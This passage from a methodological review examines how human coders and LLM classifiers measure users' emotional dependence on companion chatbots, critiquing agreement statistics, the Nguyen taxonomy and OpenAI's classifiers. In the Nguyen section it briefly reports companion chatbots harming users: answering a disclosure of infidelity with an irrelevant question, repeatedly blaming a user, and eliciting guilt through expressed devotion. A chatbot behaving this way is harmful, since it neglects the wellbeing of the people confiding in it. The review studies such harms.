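| Open question | 21, 22, 20 | .70 | .69 | .66 |
| Closed question | 12, 13, 16 | .66 | .47 | .53 |
| Simple reflection | 4, 3, 2 | .25 | .31 | .79 |
| Complex reflection | 4, 3, 0 | .55 | .00 | .00 |
| Confrontation | 0, 1, 0 | .00 | Not calculable | .00 |
| None of these | 13, 15, 12 | .82 | .66 | .68 |

GPT-4.1 did about as well as a second human on the first three codes, but it never marked a complex reflection, in which the counsellor states a meaning or emotion that the client only implied. Percent agreement would not have shown this failure, because GPT-4.1 matched the two human coders on 94% and 96% of messages for that code.

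The coders also completed a 21-item checklist for each session, recording whether the counsellor had carried out steps such as explaining confidentiality. Agreement between the two humans was moderate, with a kappa of .53. GPT-4.1's kappa was .67 with coder 2 but only .26 with coder 1. In the second session it ticked 20 of the 21 items, while the humans ticked 16 and 17, so it may have ticked too many.

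Cardozo and colleagues fairly call the study a proof of concept. The 95% confidence interval for the humans' agreement on simple reflections runs from −.20 to .70. They found no statistically significant difference in how often the three coders used any code, but with at most four complex reflections, they had almost no chance of finding one.

### Which codes suit a machine

Machines do best with codes they can recognise from the wording. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, found this with newer models and a much larger sample. Five LLMs and three trained people applied 72 codes to 2,560 messages teachers sent to an AI service. For each message, the researchers measured the overlap between two coders by dividing the number of codes both assigned by the number at least one assigned. If one coder chose A and B and the other chose B and C, the overlap would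 be 1 ÷ 3, or .33.

Overlap between human and LLM coding was .63 for messages about grading, which usually mention it directly, but only .03 for "professional development needs", which a coder often has to infer from what a teacher is struggling with.

Rare codes are also hard for machines, even when human coders agree on them. In the 2021 psychotherapy study, the program did worst on counsellor behaviour that breaks the rules of motivational interviewing, although human coders agreed on it reasonably well (alpha = .61). The program learned from labelled examples, and few of them had this code. An LLM given a written definition depends less on examples, but GPT-4.1's results on complex reflections suggest that it can still miss a rare code entirely.

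In chatbot conversations, the code "says that only the chatbot understands them" should therefore be fairly easy to apply. "Is losing the ability to make decisions alone" should be much harder, because a user may never say so and the evidence may be spread over weeks. As with dominance, designers could break this code into visible acts, such as asking the chatbot to choose between two options or to say whether a feeling is justified. They would then need to show that these acts together capture the concept.

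### The ceiling set by human disagreement

When human coders disagree with one another, a machine cannot agree perfectly with all of them. If each coder's ratings have a reliability of .50, then by the formula for weakened correlations given earlier, even an error-free program would correlate with one coder at only .71, the square root of .50. Averaging four coders' ratings would raise the reliability to .80 and the highest possible correlation to .89.

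Two of these coders would correlate at just .50, so a program can agree with a person better than a second person does. This may have happened with the checklist and coder 2. But the program may also have matched coder 2's particular coding habits, and the agreement figure would be the same either way.

Agreement between machines is even harder to interpret. In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) studied how LLM counsellors respond to clients who argue against changing. They scored each reply from 0 to 3 for goal persistence (whether it keeps the possibility of change open) and relational attunement (whether it respects the client's position). LLM coders and three people with two years of counselling training scored a sample. The table gives weighted kappas, which count large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

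| Comparison | Goal persistence | Relational attunement |
|---|---|---|
| Three trained people, average of all pairs | .13 | .42 |
| Two LLM coders from different developers | .73 | .74 |
| LLM coder and the people's combined ratings | .38 | .54 |

The people barely agreed on goal persistence, partly because one of them gave high scores for pushing the client, which the scale's designers had meant to exclude. Someone who saw only the second row would miss this disagreement and conclude that both scales worked well. The LLMs may have followed the definition more closely than the people did, or they may have shared a misreading, since models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

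The researchers could check the scores against real counselling sessions that experts had separately judged as high or low in quality. Replies from the good sessions averaged 1.56 for attunement, compared with 0.49 for the poor sessions, as expected. For goal persistence, the poor sessions scored slightly higher, at 1.95 against 1.66. Chen and colleagues reasonably explain that bad counsellors often push too hard. The expert judgements therefore support the attunement scores but do little to confirm the goal persistence scores, although the LLMs agreed equally well on both.

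Liu and colleagues also found that LLMs code similarly to one another. Even when all five of their LLMs assigned the same code to a message, human coders had assigned it only 63% of the time. Adding more LLMs to a coding team may therefore help less than adding people with different backgrounds.

### Should human labels be the standard?

Most tests of LLM coders count every departure from the human label as the machine's mistake. Two studies from 2026 dispute this.

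Liu and colleagues asked an education researcher with teaching experience to compare pairs of code sets for the same message without knowing who or what had produced them. In the 515 comparisons between a human and an LLM in which the expert had a preference, the expert chose the human's codes 265 times (51.5%) and the LLM's 250 times. By the usual standard of overlap with human coders, however, the LLMs looked poor. Their average overlap with the human coders was .30, while the humans' overlap with one another was .52.

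That near tie is an average across stronger and weaker models. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coder in 59% of decided comparisons, GPT-5.5 in 49% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Results also differed by code. The human coders agreed fairly well on when to apply "ELA skills development", which covers reading and writing skills. But when a human and an LLM differed over it, the expert endorsed 61% of the LLMs' uses and only 30% of the humans'. For "tiered scaffolding", which means adjusting support to pupils' levels, the expert endorsed 86% of the humans' uses and 27% of the LLMs'.

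This is good evidence that trained people can share a mistake, or at least a habit that an informed outsider rejects. It is weaker evidence about who was right, because there was only one expert. The three best-performing LLMs assigned more codes per message than the humans did, so this expert may have preferred generous coding. The results for individual codes are also uncertain, because the median code had only 18 disputed cases.

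In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) argue instead that many disagreements have no right answer. The three researchers and 13 LLMs applied one yes-or-no code from each of 14 political science studies to 100 texts per study.

In the seven studies where the humans agreed more with each other, their average alpha was .61, and every LLM except the oldest had an alpha with them between .47 and .64. In the other seven, the humans' alpha was .28, and the same LLMs had alphas with them between .29 and .44. Humans and LLMs also had trouble with the same texts. In the first group of studies, LLMs matched a third human on 89% of texts when the other two humans agreed, but on 66% when those two disagreed.

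The researchers then rewrote one vague codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Alpha among the human coders rose from .27 to .64, and most of the newer LLMs also improved, so much of the apparent coder error came from the instructions.

The main limitation is that the human coders had no training or practice and did not discuss difficult cases. Nakamura and colleagues chose this so that people and LLMs would have the same information, but it means the LLMs matched careful readers, not a trained coding team like those in couples research. GPT-5.5 also helped write the codebooks, which may have made them easier for LLMs to follow.

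The difference in training may explain why the two studies seem to conflict. Liu and colleagues' human coders had practised together for three rounds, and they agreed with each other much more than with the LLMs. Some of that extra agreement probably came from shared understandings that they never wrote into the definitions. An LLM can't apply these unwritten rules, so a coding team should write down every decision it makes about a borderline case.

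Neither study is a reason to stop collecting human labels. Liu and colleagues needed a human expert to find the human coders' mistakes, and Nakamura and colleagues needed disagreement among human coders to show which texts were ambiguous. Researchers should treat human labels as evidence about the right code, and investigate when a capable LLM repeatedly disagrees with them.

### How to validate a classifier

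*Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026), a study of chatbots and domestic abuse, gives an example of a careful check on machine coding. The researchers sent seven LLMs a request in nine languages from a fictional woman who wanted help apologising to her partner for refusing to let him track her location, and collected 3,528 replies. Two LLMs coded all the replies, and the researchers recoded those on which the LLMs differed. Ten native speakers with experience in gender-based violence work, in two groups, then coded 542 of the replies without seeing which model had written them, and agreed on a final code for each.

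| Code | Kappa with the human consensus |
|---|---|
| Whether the reply contains the apology, and in what form | .91 |
| Affirms the woman's autonomy | .85 |
| Names the partner's behaviour as control | .80 |
| Counters her self-blame | .65 |

The separate figures for each code show that the last one needs more care than the others. These figures include the researchers' corrections, so the LLMs would probably have done worse on their own.

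A team building a classifier for unhealthy dependence needs a similar set of human labels for every code, taken from conversations that were not used to train the classifier or adjust its prompt. Each user's conversations should all go into either development or the test. The 2018 couples study split its data by couple in the same way, so that the program could not score well by recognising a couple's favourite topics.

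The set also has to contain enough true cases. Estimating a recall of 80% to within about eight percentage points takes roughly 96. If 1% of messages are exclusivity claims, people would have to read about 9,600 random messages to find that many. They can read fewer if they oversample messages that look relevant and adjust for this afterwards. They still need to read some messages that the classifier did not flag to find out what it misses.

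At least two people should code the test set separately, so the team can compare how closely the classifier agrees with each person to how closely the people agree with each other. An expert who doesn't know the source of each label can then judge a sample of the disagreements, as in Liu and colleagues' study, though several experts would be better.

The team should repeat these comparisons for different groups of users. In Chang and colleagues' study, kappa for the apology code ranged from .77 in French to .97 in Arabic and Hindi, which few people would have predicted. The human labels need checking too. Baucom and colleagues describe studies of parents and children in which coders from a majority ethnic group tended to rate minority families more negatively than majority ones. A classifier that learns from such labels will probably repeat the bias, and if the team tests it against the same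 coders' labels, the biased ratings will count as correct. Some coders should therefore come from the groups whose conversations they code.

The team should test the LLM coder again after any change to the model or prompt. When Chen and colleagues told their LLM coders to quote the words that kept the conversation on the topic of change, weighted kappa between the LLMs on goal persistence rose from .45 to .73. Nakamura and colleagues' clearer codebook helped most models but made two small ones worse. Results can also vary between identical runs. Liu and colleagues ran four LLMs twice with the same settings, and the least consistent gave exactly the same codes for only 71% of messages. A fixed test set reveals such changes, much as old recordings reveal drift among human coders. The team should also add new conversations regularly, because users and chatbots change.

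Even a well-tested classifier gives a biased count if its errors don't cancel out. Suppose 4% of conversations in each of two languages contain a certain behaviour. The classifier catches 80% of these cases in both languages, but it wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations in the first language and 3% in the second. It will flag 4.2% of conversations in the first and 6.1% in the second, and the company may conclude that speakers of the second language have a bigger problem.

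If the team knows the error rates, it can correct the counts:

True prevalence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

For the second language this gives (6.1% − 3%) ÷ (80% − 3%), or 4%. But the result is sensitive to mistakes in the error rates. If the team thought the false-alarm rate was 2% instead of 3%, it would get 5.2%. It should report a range that reflects its uncertainty about those rates.

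This formula assumes that every conversation has a correct label. When some do not, Nakamura and colleagues suggest estimating a range. If 3% of conversations clearly contain the behaviour and another 4% are ambiguous, the prevalence lies between 3% and 7%. To avoid having people read everything, they use differences between LLMs' labels to estimate which texts are ambiguous, then correct that estimate with a random sample that people have reviewed. The random sample is essential because LLMs can all give the same label to a text that a careful reader would find ambiguous.

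## What did a full coding study of companion-chatbot conversations find?

In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published a study that combines most of the steps described so far. They wrote a coding scheme for dependence on companion chatbots, applied it to real conversations, measured agreement for each code and tested whether LLMs could do the coding instead.

The conversations came from participants in an earlier survey. For *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) paid US adults $5 to answer questions about their Replika or Character.AI companion, and another $15 if they shared their chat history. Of the 303 people in the final sample, 167 shared theirs. People with embarrassing chats had a reason to decline, so the most intimate conversations may be missing. Nguyen's team used conversations from 110 adults and removed 41 role-play transcripts, which left 114.

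### The Taxonomy of Relational Risks

The Taxonomy of Relational Risks has 14 codes for behaviour that may indicate emotional overreliance and 35 codes for relational harm.

To write the overreliance codes, the researchers searched for work on companion chatbots, found about 600 candidate papers and kept 44. They turned the psychological ideas in those papers into behaviour that a coder could see in a single turn. For example, a coder judges whether a message shows the user relying on the chatbot for comfort, not whether the user is emotionally dependent. The table gives shortened definitions and the number of times each code appears in the final data.

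| Code | What the user does | Times coded | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing private life | Discloses something personally meaningful | 608 | 35 |
| Genuine companion | Treats the chatbot as a friend or partner, or as having feelings | 457 | 58 |
| Parasocial trust | Asks for, accepts or acts on its personal advice | 201 | 22 |
| Emotional dependence | Relies on it for comfort, calm or closeness | 178 | 16 |
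| Emotional deference | Lets it interpret their feelings or make serious personal judgements | 87 | 13 |
| Role-adherence distress | Gets upset when it acts out of character | 42 | 8 |
| Emotional contagion | Shows an emotion that its words brought on | 32 | 9 |
| Attachment distress | Fears or grieves losing it, or a change in it | 27 | 2 |
| Identity integration | Describes it as part of who they are | 26 | 3 |
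| Distress after conflict | Feels hurt, betrayed or rejected by it | 24 | 6 |
| Exclusivity claim | Presents it as supportive or understanding in a way people are not | 16 | 5 |
| Feeling less alone | Says it fills a gap in human company | 7 | 4 |
| No need to talk to others | Says it reduces their wish for human company | 5 | 5 |
| Compulsive return | Reports trying to cut down and coming back | 1 | 1 |

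A single turn can have several codes. If a user wrote, "Nobody gets me like you do, so tell me whether I should forgive my mum", a coder could reasonably code it as an exclusivity claim, sharing private life and emotional deference.

The harm codes draw more directly on relationship science. The researchers took them from 69 papers, many about friendships, families, couples and therapy between people. Twenty codes describe harm to the individual, such as sadness or lost confidence. Ten describe harm to a relationship with the chatbot or another person, such as a loss of trust. The other five describe harm to a person's wider social life, such as isolation or divorce. Coders were supposed to mark a harm only if the conversation linked it to the chatbot.

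### How well the coders agreed

Five of the researchers did the coding, after two practice rounds on five transcripts that contained many codes. Three to five of them read each transcript from the beginning and independently labelled every user turn. They then reviewed the combined labels, accepted or disputed them, and kept those that a majority supported.

This is much less than the months of training that coders of couples usually receive. The coders may have needed less because they had helped to write the manual. But they may also have shared unwritten rules, so a company that gave the manual to new coders could get quite different results.

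The researchers calculated agreement from the labels coders assigned before seeing one another's. The median Krippendorff's alpha was .76, and 34 of the 36 codes for which they could calculate it reached at least .60. The two exceptions were distress after conflict (.58) and compulsive return (.53). The other 13 codes, all for harms, had no confirmed instances. Nguyen and colleagues published a figure for each code, which many of the couples studies Heyman reviewed did not do.

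The raw agreement figures are harder to interpret because they probably leave out most of the turns that every coder left blank. The median was 76.5%, which is too low for codes this rare if the calculation included every turn. For example, the final data contain 16 exclusivity claims among 12,726 user turns. Two coders who disagreed about that code 50 times would still match on 99.6% of all turns, but the published figure for the code is 67%.

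Alpha seems to have been calculated on a different set of turns from raw agreement. For the divorce code, raw agreement was 33.3% and alpha was .66. Two coders who agree on only a third of yes-or-no decisions agree less often than they would by tossing coins, so their alpha could not be above zero. Even if the 33.3% counts only decisions on which all three to five coders agreed, alpha could be no higher than about .5.

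According to its text, the study reports the number of units behind each estimate, but the appendix table gives only the number of confirmed instances. The alphas are therefore reasonable evidence of agreement on the common codes, but for a code like compulsive return, with one confirmed instance, a reader can't tell how many decisions the alpha is based on.

### A few users account for most of the codes

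At least one overreliance code appeared in 72 of the 114 transcripts, or 63.2%. Only 9.8% of user turns had one.

The coded turns were unevenly spread across transcripts. The median transcript of the 72 had four coded turns, but the top five had 294, 240, 89, 81 and 51. Those five contained 60.7% of all coded turns, and the top two contained 43%. All 27 instances of attachment distress came from two transcripts. Any statistic based on turns, such as the share of codes about trust, therefore mostly describes a handful of people.

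Counting transcripts avoids this problem, but longer transcripts have more chances to contain a code. If every turn had a 1% chance of receiving a code, 18% of 20-turn transcripts would contain one, compared with 95% of 300-turn transcripts. The 72 transcripts with a code averaged 127 user turns, while the other 42 averaged about 85. The 63.2% figure would probably have been lower if everyone had donated only a single evening's conversation.

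### What the harms looked like

Harm appeared in 12 transcripts (10.5%), each from a different user. Coders marked it 117 times, most often as negative emotions (37), dependency (19), anger (14) and distress (9).

In some cases the chatbot made things worse. A man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it responded by asking his name. He was furious and said he felt it wasn't listening. When another user discussed trouble with her boyfriend, the chatbot repeatedly traced the problem to her own emotional patterns, and she told it she felt blamed.

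A third user told her companion, Alaric, that she felt guilty for not making more time for it, just after it had expressed admiration and continuous support. Her guilt resembles the sense of obligation that Laestadius and colleagues found among early Replika users. The taxonomy has codes for her guilt and her affection but none for what Alaric wrote. Nguyen and colleagues intend their scheme to complement others that classify harmful behaviour by chatbots. Someone studying why users become dependent would need both kinds of scheme.

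In other cases, the link between the chatbot and the harm is weaker. One user felt bad after a conversation made her realise that she shouldn't have mocked her boyfriend's interests. The researchers describe this as a negative emotion that occurred alongside disclosure, but a friend or therapist might have been pleased to prompt the same regret. Another user cried while discussing her own infidelity with a chatbot that played a dating coach, but she might have cried discussing it with anyone.

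The single instance of divorce presumably belongs to the man whose wife had cheated, since no other case summary mentions a user's spouse. The chatbot suggested that leaving might help him heal, but the affair seems a more likely cause of a divorce than that advice. One user's conversations centred on a fictional breakup, so removing the role-play transcripts had not removed all the fiction.

### Testing LLMs on the 14 overreliance codes

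The researchers built a separate yes-or-no detector for each overreliance code. Each detector prompted an LLM with the code's definition, some decision rules and the message to classify, along with up to five messages on either side. The researchers used three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 4.7, because privacy restrictions prevented them from sending the conversations to closed ones.

The researchers tried prompts with no examples, with seven examples chosen at random, and with seven that the human coders had agreed on well. None of the examples came from the user whose message the model was classifying. They ran each prompt on each of the three models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and also took the models' majority vote, which made 24 setups for each code.

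In each test set, one in five messages had the code the detector was meant to find. Half of the others had a different overreliance code, so a detector could not do well just by recognising emotional talk.

The researchers scored the detectors with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

They called a detector satisfactory if its F1 was at least .70 and its macro-F1 was at least .80. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "yes" answers and the F1 for "no" answers. At least one setup met both criteria for 12 of the 14 codes. The table shows the best result for some of the codes.

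| Code | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity claim | 100% | 92% | .96 |
| Emotional deference | 100% | 87% | .93 |
| Parasocial trust | 89% | 94% | .91 |
| Sharing private life | 79% | 91% | .85 |
| Emotional dependence | 79% | 78% | .78 |
| Genuine companion | 63% | 79% | .70 |
| No need to talk to others | No correct flags | 0% | .00 |
| Compulsive return | No correct flags | 0% | .00 |

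The results for exclusivity claims and deference are encouraging because users often express both in fairly explicit words. "Genuine companion" was harder to identify, and only one of the 24 setups reached an F1 of .70. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that users who treat a chatbot as a companion sound much like users who are simply being friendly.

For two of the codes, no setup found a single case. The highest macro-F1 for either was .44, which is what a detector would score by always answering "no". These were the rarest codes, with five instances of one and one of the other, so the test is weak evidence about whether LLMs could recognise them given more examples. But both are central to unhealthy dependence, and nobody has yet shown that these detectors can find them.

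The scores for the successful codes are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best of 24 setups for each code using the same messages on which they report its score. Some setups will do well on a small set of messages by luck, and choosing the highest scorer favours them. Testing the chosen setups on conversations that weren't used to select them would have shown how much of their advantage was real.

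The test sets also seem to have been very small for some codes. For feeling less alone, every setup's recall was 0%, 50% or 100%, which suggests two test cases. One setup found both with no false alarms, giving it a perfect F1. For emotional contagion, every recall figure is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests six cases. The best detector apparently found five of them, but a detector with a true recall of 40% could occasionally do that by chance.

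The best setup also varied by code. Random examples raised the average F1 of the setups without reasoning from .59 to .64, but they made Gemma worse at detecting distress after conflict. Voting raised the F1 for identity integration to .91, compared with .83 for the best single model using the same prompts, but it did not consistently help.

Exclusivity claims were also far more common in the test sets than in ordinary conversations. Coders found one in about every 800 user turns, while the test sets had one in every five messages. The researchers warn that precision would differ at natural rates.

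### Do the reliance codes measure overreliance?

The most common code was sharing private life, which people in healthy relationships do all the time. *The Role of Relational Entitlement, Self-Disclosure and Perceived Partner Responsiveness*, a diary study of couples, draws on a standard model in which intimacy grows when one partner discloses something and the other responds with empathy. Researchers who treat disclosure to a chatbot as a warning sign need evidence that it means something different than it does between partners.

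*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found a little evidence that the link between disclosure and well-being depends on why people use a chatbot. In its survey of 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI, people who disclosed more had lower well-being if they said companionship was their main reason for using it, and very slightly higher well-being otherwise. However, this difference was not statistically significant when the researchers instead identified companionship use from people's descriptions of the relationship.

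A follow-up study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 439 Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. Those who disclosed more in the first survey tended to disclose more in the second, and more disclosure in the second survey went with slightly lower well-being and less time spent with people in person. The estimated effect of early disclosure through later disclosure was tiny, at −.02 on a standardised scale. Because the second survey measured both later disclosure and well-being, lower well-being may have led people to disclose more. Also, about 63% of the original participants did not take the second survey.

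These studies justify continuing to record disclosure, but not treating disclosure alone as a sign of overreliance. The widower who tells his Replika about his day would receive the codes for disclosure and for a genuine companion. The nurse who vents after night shifts would receive the codes for sharing private life and for emotional dependence. Both would be among the 63.2%, although neither is unhealthily dependent.

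The codes closest to the definition of unhealthy dependence are compulsive return, exclusivity claims, no need to talk to others and emotional deference. Together they make up 109 of the 1,711 overreliance codes, or 6.4%. Without emotional deference, the share falls to 1.3%.

The published counts also limit how much the headline figure can depend on the two most common codes, sharing private life and genuine companion. If those codes were removed, at least 22 transcripts would still contain an overreliance code, because parasocial trust alone appears in that many. The remaining share could therefore be anywhere from 19% to 63%. The lower figure would suggest that most of the headline number comes from people confiding in a chatbot or being friendly to it.

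Parasocial trust has a similar difficulty, because acting on a chatbot's personal advice counts as trust whether the advice is to cut off friends or to call them. One of the 12 users with a harm code had followed a chatbot's suggestion to talk to other people about her problems, and said it had helped. The researchers give this as an example of growing trust in the chatbot. The taxonomy has no codes for signs that a user is doing well, so coders could not record that the advice had led her towards other people.

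### Harms that repeat the reliance codes

The researchers separate reliance from harm to study whether the two occur together, but their list of harms includes "dependency" and "attachment". The overreliance code for emotional dependence covers relying on the chatbot for support, comfort or closeness, while the harm code for dependency covers relying on it for support, care or guidance when this becomes "potentially problematic". One of their examples of dependency is a user who thanked the chatbot and said talking to it had brought her some relief.

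Finding these two codes together adds little information. Relationship scientists have a similar problem with questionnaires. If two scales contain nearly the same questions, one will predict the other whatever is happening in people's relationships. In *Predicting relationship quality with itself?*, researchers gathered 512 items from 29 scales that measure satisfaction and related qualities such as trust. Removing duplicates, merging items with equivalent wording and making other edits left 206.

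The overlap is large enough to change the results. For each of the five most common overreliance codes, the next table divides the published count of pairings with a harm code by the number of times coders used the overreliance code. It then repeats the calculation without dependency and attachment.

| Overreliance code | Pairings with any harm | Per 100 uses of the code | Per 100, without dependency and attachment |
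|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing private life | 26 | 4 | About 3 |
| Genuine companion | 27 | 6 | 4 |
| Parasocial trust | 21 | 10 | About 5 |
| Emotional dependence | 25 | 14 | About 5 |
| Emotional deference | 20 | 23 | 14 to 16 |

Dependency and attachment account for about 40% of the pairings. Without them, emotional dependence looks no more closely tied to harm than parasocial trust. Emotional deference, the most direct sign of reduced autonomy among the five, still looks more closely tied to it. But all these pairings come from at most 12 people, and one talkative user could have produced much of the difference.

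Distress causes a similar overlap. The study uses a user's complaint that Alaric no longer seemed to care whether she came back as an example of attachment distress, an overreliance code. It later uses what looks like the same message, paraphrased slightly differently, as an example of distress as a harm. Three of the 14 overreliance codes include distress in their definitions, so they will tend to occur with harm codes for sadness, anger and negative emotions.

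*Investigating Care Dependency and Its Relation to Outcome (ICARE)*, a study of day treatment for depression, separates patients' dependency from the outcome of their treatment and examines how dependency affects that outcome. The taxonomy would be clearer if its designers did the same, moving dependency and attachment out of the harms and keeping outcomes such as lost confidence and isolation.

Even then, counting pairings would not show that reliance makes harm more likely. To test that, researchers would have to compare how often harm occurs among users with and without each reliance code, ideally measuring reliance first.

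### Looking for patterns instead of single codes

Nguyen and colleagues argue that treating a chatbot as a companion is more informative when it recurs alongside dependence, deference, exclusivity or distress. They do not claim that any single code establishes dependence or harm, and they advise against combining the codes into one overreliance score. However, the 63.2% figure combines them in a somewhat similar way, because it counts any transcript with at least one of the 14 codes.

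The researchers' position is sensible, but they did not test whether any particular combination of codes identifies people in trouble. Some users donated much more of their chat history than others, so the researchers could not consistently track how reliance developed.

Existing survey answers may allow a first test. The survey by Hwang and colleagues measured attachment and asked users whether they spent a lot of time thinking about their companion, felt an urge to use it more and could see themselves becoming restless without it. If the patterns matter, users whose messages combine deference with exclusivity should score higher on those questions than users who only confide in the chatbot. Nguyen and colleagues do not report this comparison. The result would be very uncertain because only five transcripts contain exclusivity claims, but it would test whether the codes relate at all to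 users' own reports of dependence.

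## How do AI companies measure dependence, and do their methods meet coding standards?

Nguyen and colleagues had five people code 114 transcripts from volunteers. OpenAI and Anthropic can run classifiers over millions of conversations, and both have published estimates based almost entirely on text that no person read. An LLM coder at that scale needs the same checks as a student who codes couples' arguments, and arguably needs them more, because one badly worded instruction affects every conversation.

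### OpenAI and MIT's classifiers for emotional cues

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked papers about ChatGPT. One, by Fang and colleagues, covers the four-week trial described earlier. The other, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), describes 25 classifiers and applies them to both the trial's conversations and ordinary ChatGPT use.

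The classifiers check for "affective cues", or signs that emotion is shaping the exchange, a category much broader than dependence. Five broad classifiers check a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and potential dependence. Another 20 check for specific behaviours: 12 in the user's messages, six in the chatbot's and two in a message and its reply together. The table paraphrases some of them.

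| Classifier | Whose message | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking support | User | Does the user want comfort or emotional support? |
| Prefer chatbot | User | Would the user rather discuss feelings with the chatbot than with people? |
| Distress from unavailability | User | Is the user upset when the chatbot is unavailable or unresponsive? |
| Demands | Chatbot | Is the chatbot needy or clingy? |
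| Pet name | Chatbot | Does the chatbot call the user something like "honey"? |
| Relationship title | Both | Does either side ask for or accept a title such as "girlfriend"? |

Each classifier is a short prompt that an LLM answers with yes, no or unsure. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore fiction that the user wants help writing. A narrow classifier runs only if a related broad one has returned yes, which saves computation.

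Phang and colleagues published the prompts, so anyone can see what the codes mean, and they coded the chatbot's behavior as well as the user's. But most definitions are only a sentence or two long and give little guidance on borderline cases. The prompt for distress from unavailability also includes frustration when the chatbot fails to serve the user's purpose, so a programmer who gets frustrated with ChatGPT over a wrong answer could be coded as distressed by its unavailability.

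The unit of analysis differed between the two sets of data. In the trial, the LLM judged each message, and a conversation counted as a yes if any message did. For ordinary use, the LLM judged each conversation as a whole.

The rule used in the trial inflates the results for long conversations, because a classifier has more chances to flag a message by mistake. Phang and colleagues tried a correction that asks how likely a random sample of K messages would be to include a flagged one. If m of a conversation's N messages are flagged, and N is at least K, its score is:

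1 − (ways to choose K messages from the N − m unflagged ones ÷ ways to choose K from all N)

With a K of 10, one flagged message out of 100 gives a score of .10 instead of 1. The correction lowered the heaviest users' scores relative to everyone else's but left the overall pattern much the same. The main results use the uncorrected scores.

The weakest part of the study is its check of the classifiers against human judgement. Phang and colleagues say they validated each classifier on "a small set of internal conversation examples", but they don't say how many examples there were, who labelled them or how often the classifier was right. They present the results as descriptive statistics, not precise judgements of individual conversations.

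One published rate suggests that a proper check of the loneliness classifier would have been useful. Among heavy users who strongly disagreed that ChatGPT was a friend, it flagged an average of 57% of conversations for signs of loneliness, which seems implausibly high. A loose first filter does little harm if the narrower classifiers are accurate, but its rate is not an estimate of how many users are lonely.

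### Do the cues match what users report?

Phang and colleagues had evidence from outside the transcripts, which studies of automated coding often lack. They surveyed ChatGPT users through a pop-up and received 4,076 responses. They could match the answers to classifier results for about 400 people, all heavy users of voice mode who spoke mainly English to it.

The table shows the average share of conversations that three of the classifiers each labeled "yes", for people at either end of the scale on two survey statements.

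| Classifier | "Friend": strongly disagree | "Friend": strongly agree | "Upset to lose access": strongly disagree | "Upset to lose access": strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking support | 10.8% | 21.4% | 7.7% | 17.7% |
| Affectionate language | 15.0% | 26.6% | 17.0% | 20.7% |
| Chatbot uses a pet name | 0.8% | 11.2% | 0.5% | 5.9% |

People who considered ChatGPT a friend had more emotional conversations with it. The classifier for potential dependence also flagged more of their conversations, 11.2% compared with 4.7% for people who strongly disagreed that it was a friend. This is some evidence that the classifiers detect something real, but considering a chatbot a friend is closer to attachment than to unhealthy dependence.

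The statement about being upset to lose access is closer to dependence, but people's answers to it match the classifier results less closely. Affectionate language barely varied with the answer. Support seeking was lowest among people who strongly disagreed, but those who disagreed less strongly had almost the same rate (16.1%) as those who strongly agreed. The published results for this statement cover only six classifiers and omit the two most relevant, potential dependence and distress from unavailability.

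The trial's results support the same conclusion. Participants who were lonelier or less sociable at the start showed more emotional cues in their conversations. Phang and colleagues did not find a similar pattern among participants who initially scored higher for emotional dependence or problematic use. The cues therefore seem to track loneliness better than dependence, and a company that used them to detect dependence might mostly identify lonely users.

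Heavier users reported more dependence by the end and showed more cues. But their conversations also tended to be longer, so this does not show that the cues themselves indicate dependence.

### What the trial added to the platform data

Combining usage data with a trial was most useful for studying the effect of voice. In a preliminary analysis of 398,707 ordinary conversations, most classifiers flagged emotional cues three to ten times as often in voice as in text. But when the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text in the trial, they found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional cues. They suggest that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

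The trial also compared a warm, expressive voice with a formal one. The chatbot showed more emotional cues with the expressive voice, but users did not consistently show more. A classifier that gave each conversation a single score for emotion could not have separated the chatbot's cues from the users'.

Data from ordinary use was better than the trial for finding extreme cases. Among about 6,000 heavy users, most triggered most of the classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations, while a few triggered some classifiers in more than half. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar concentration among their volunteers. The trial probably included very few extreme cases, since many participants used the chatbot little more than the daily minimum.

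### OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% of weekly users

In October 2025, OpenAI moved from studying emotional cues to estimating how many users might have a problem. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT".

OpenAI bases the estimate on a taxonomy of emotional reliance meant to separate healthy engagement from concerning use. Its example of concerning use is exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. That example is quite close to unhealthy dependence, but "heightened attachment" could describe many people who are doing well, including the widower with his Replika. OpenAI did not publish the taxonomy with the estimate, so readers can't tell which description fits the people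 it counted.

It also isn't clear how many flagged messages it takes for a user to be flagged. If the flagged users sent as many messages as everyone else, about a fifth of their messages would have been flagged (0.03 ÷ 0.15). If they sent five times as many, the figure would be about 4%. The published numbers could describe users who made one remark in a bad week or users who raised the same theme constantly, which would be very different findings.

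More than 170 clinicians contributed to OpenAI's work, but mostly by judging the chatbot. They wrote ideal replies, rated replies from different models and gave general advice. OpenAI also says it reviews its definitions with outside experts. It reports that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, but this does not show whether two clinicians would agree that a particular user was too attached.

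Even for replies, the clinicians' agreement of 71% to 77% is hard to interpret because it includes agreement by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance, would be .42 to .54 if each clinician called half of the replies desirable, but only .09 to .28 if each called 80% of them desirable.

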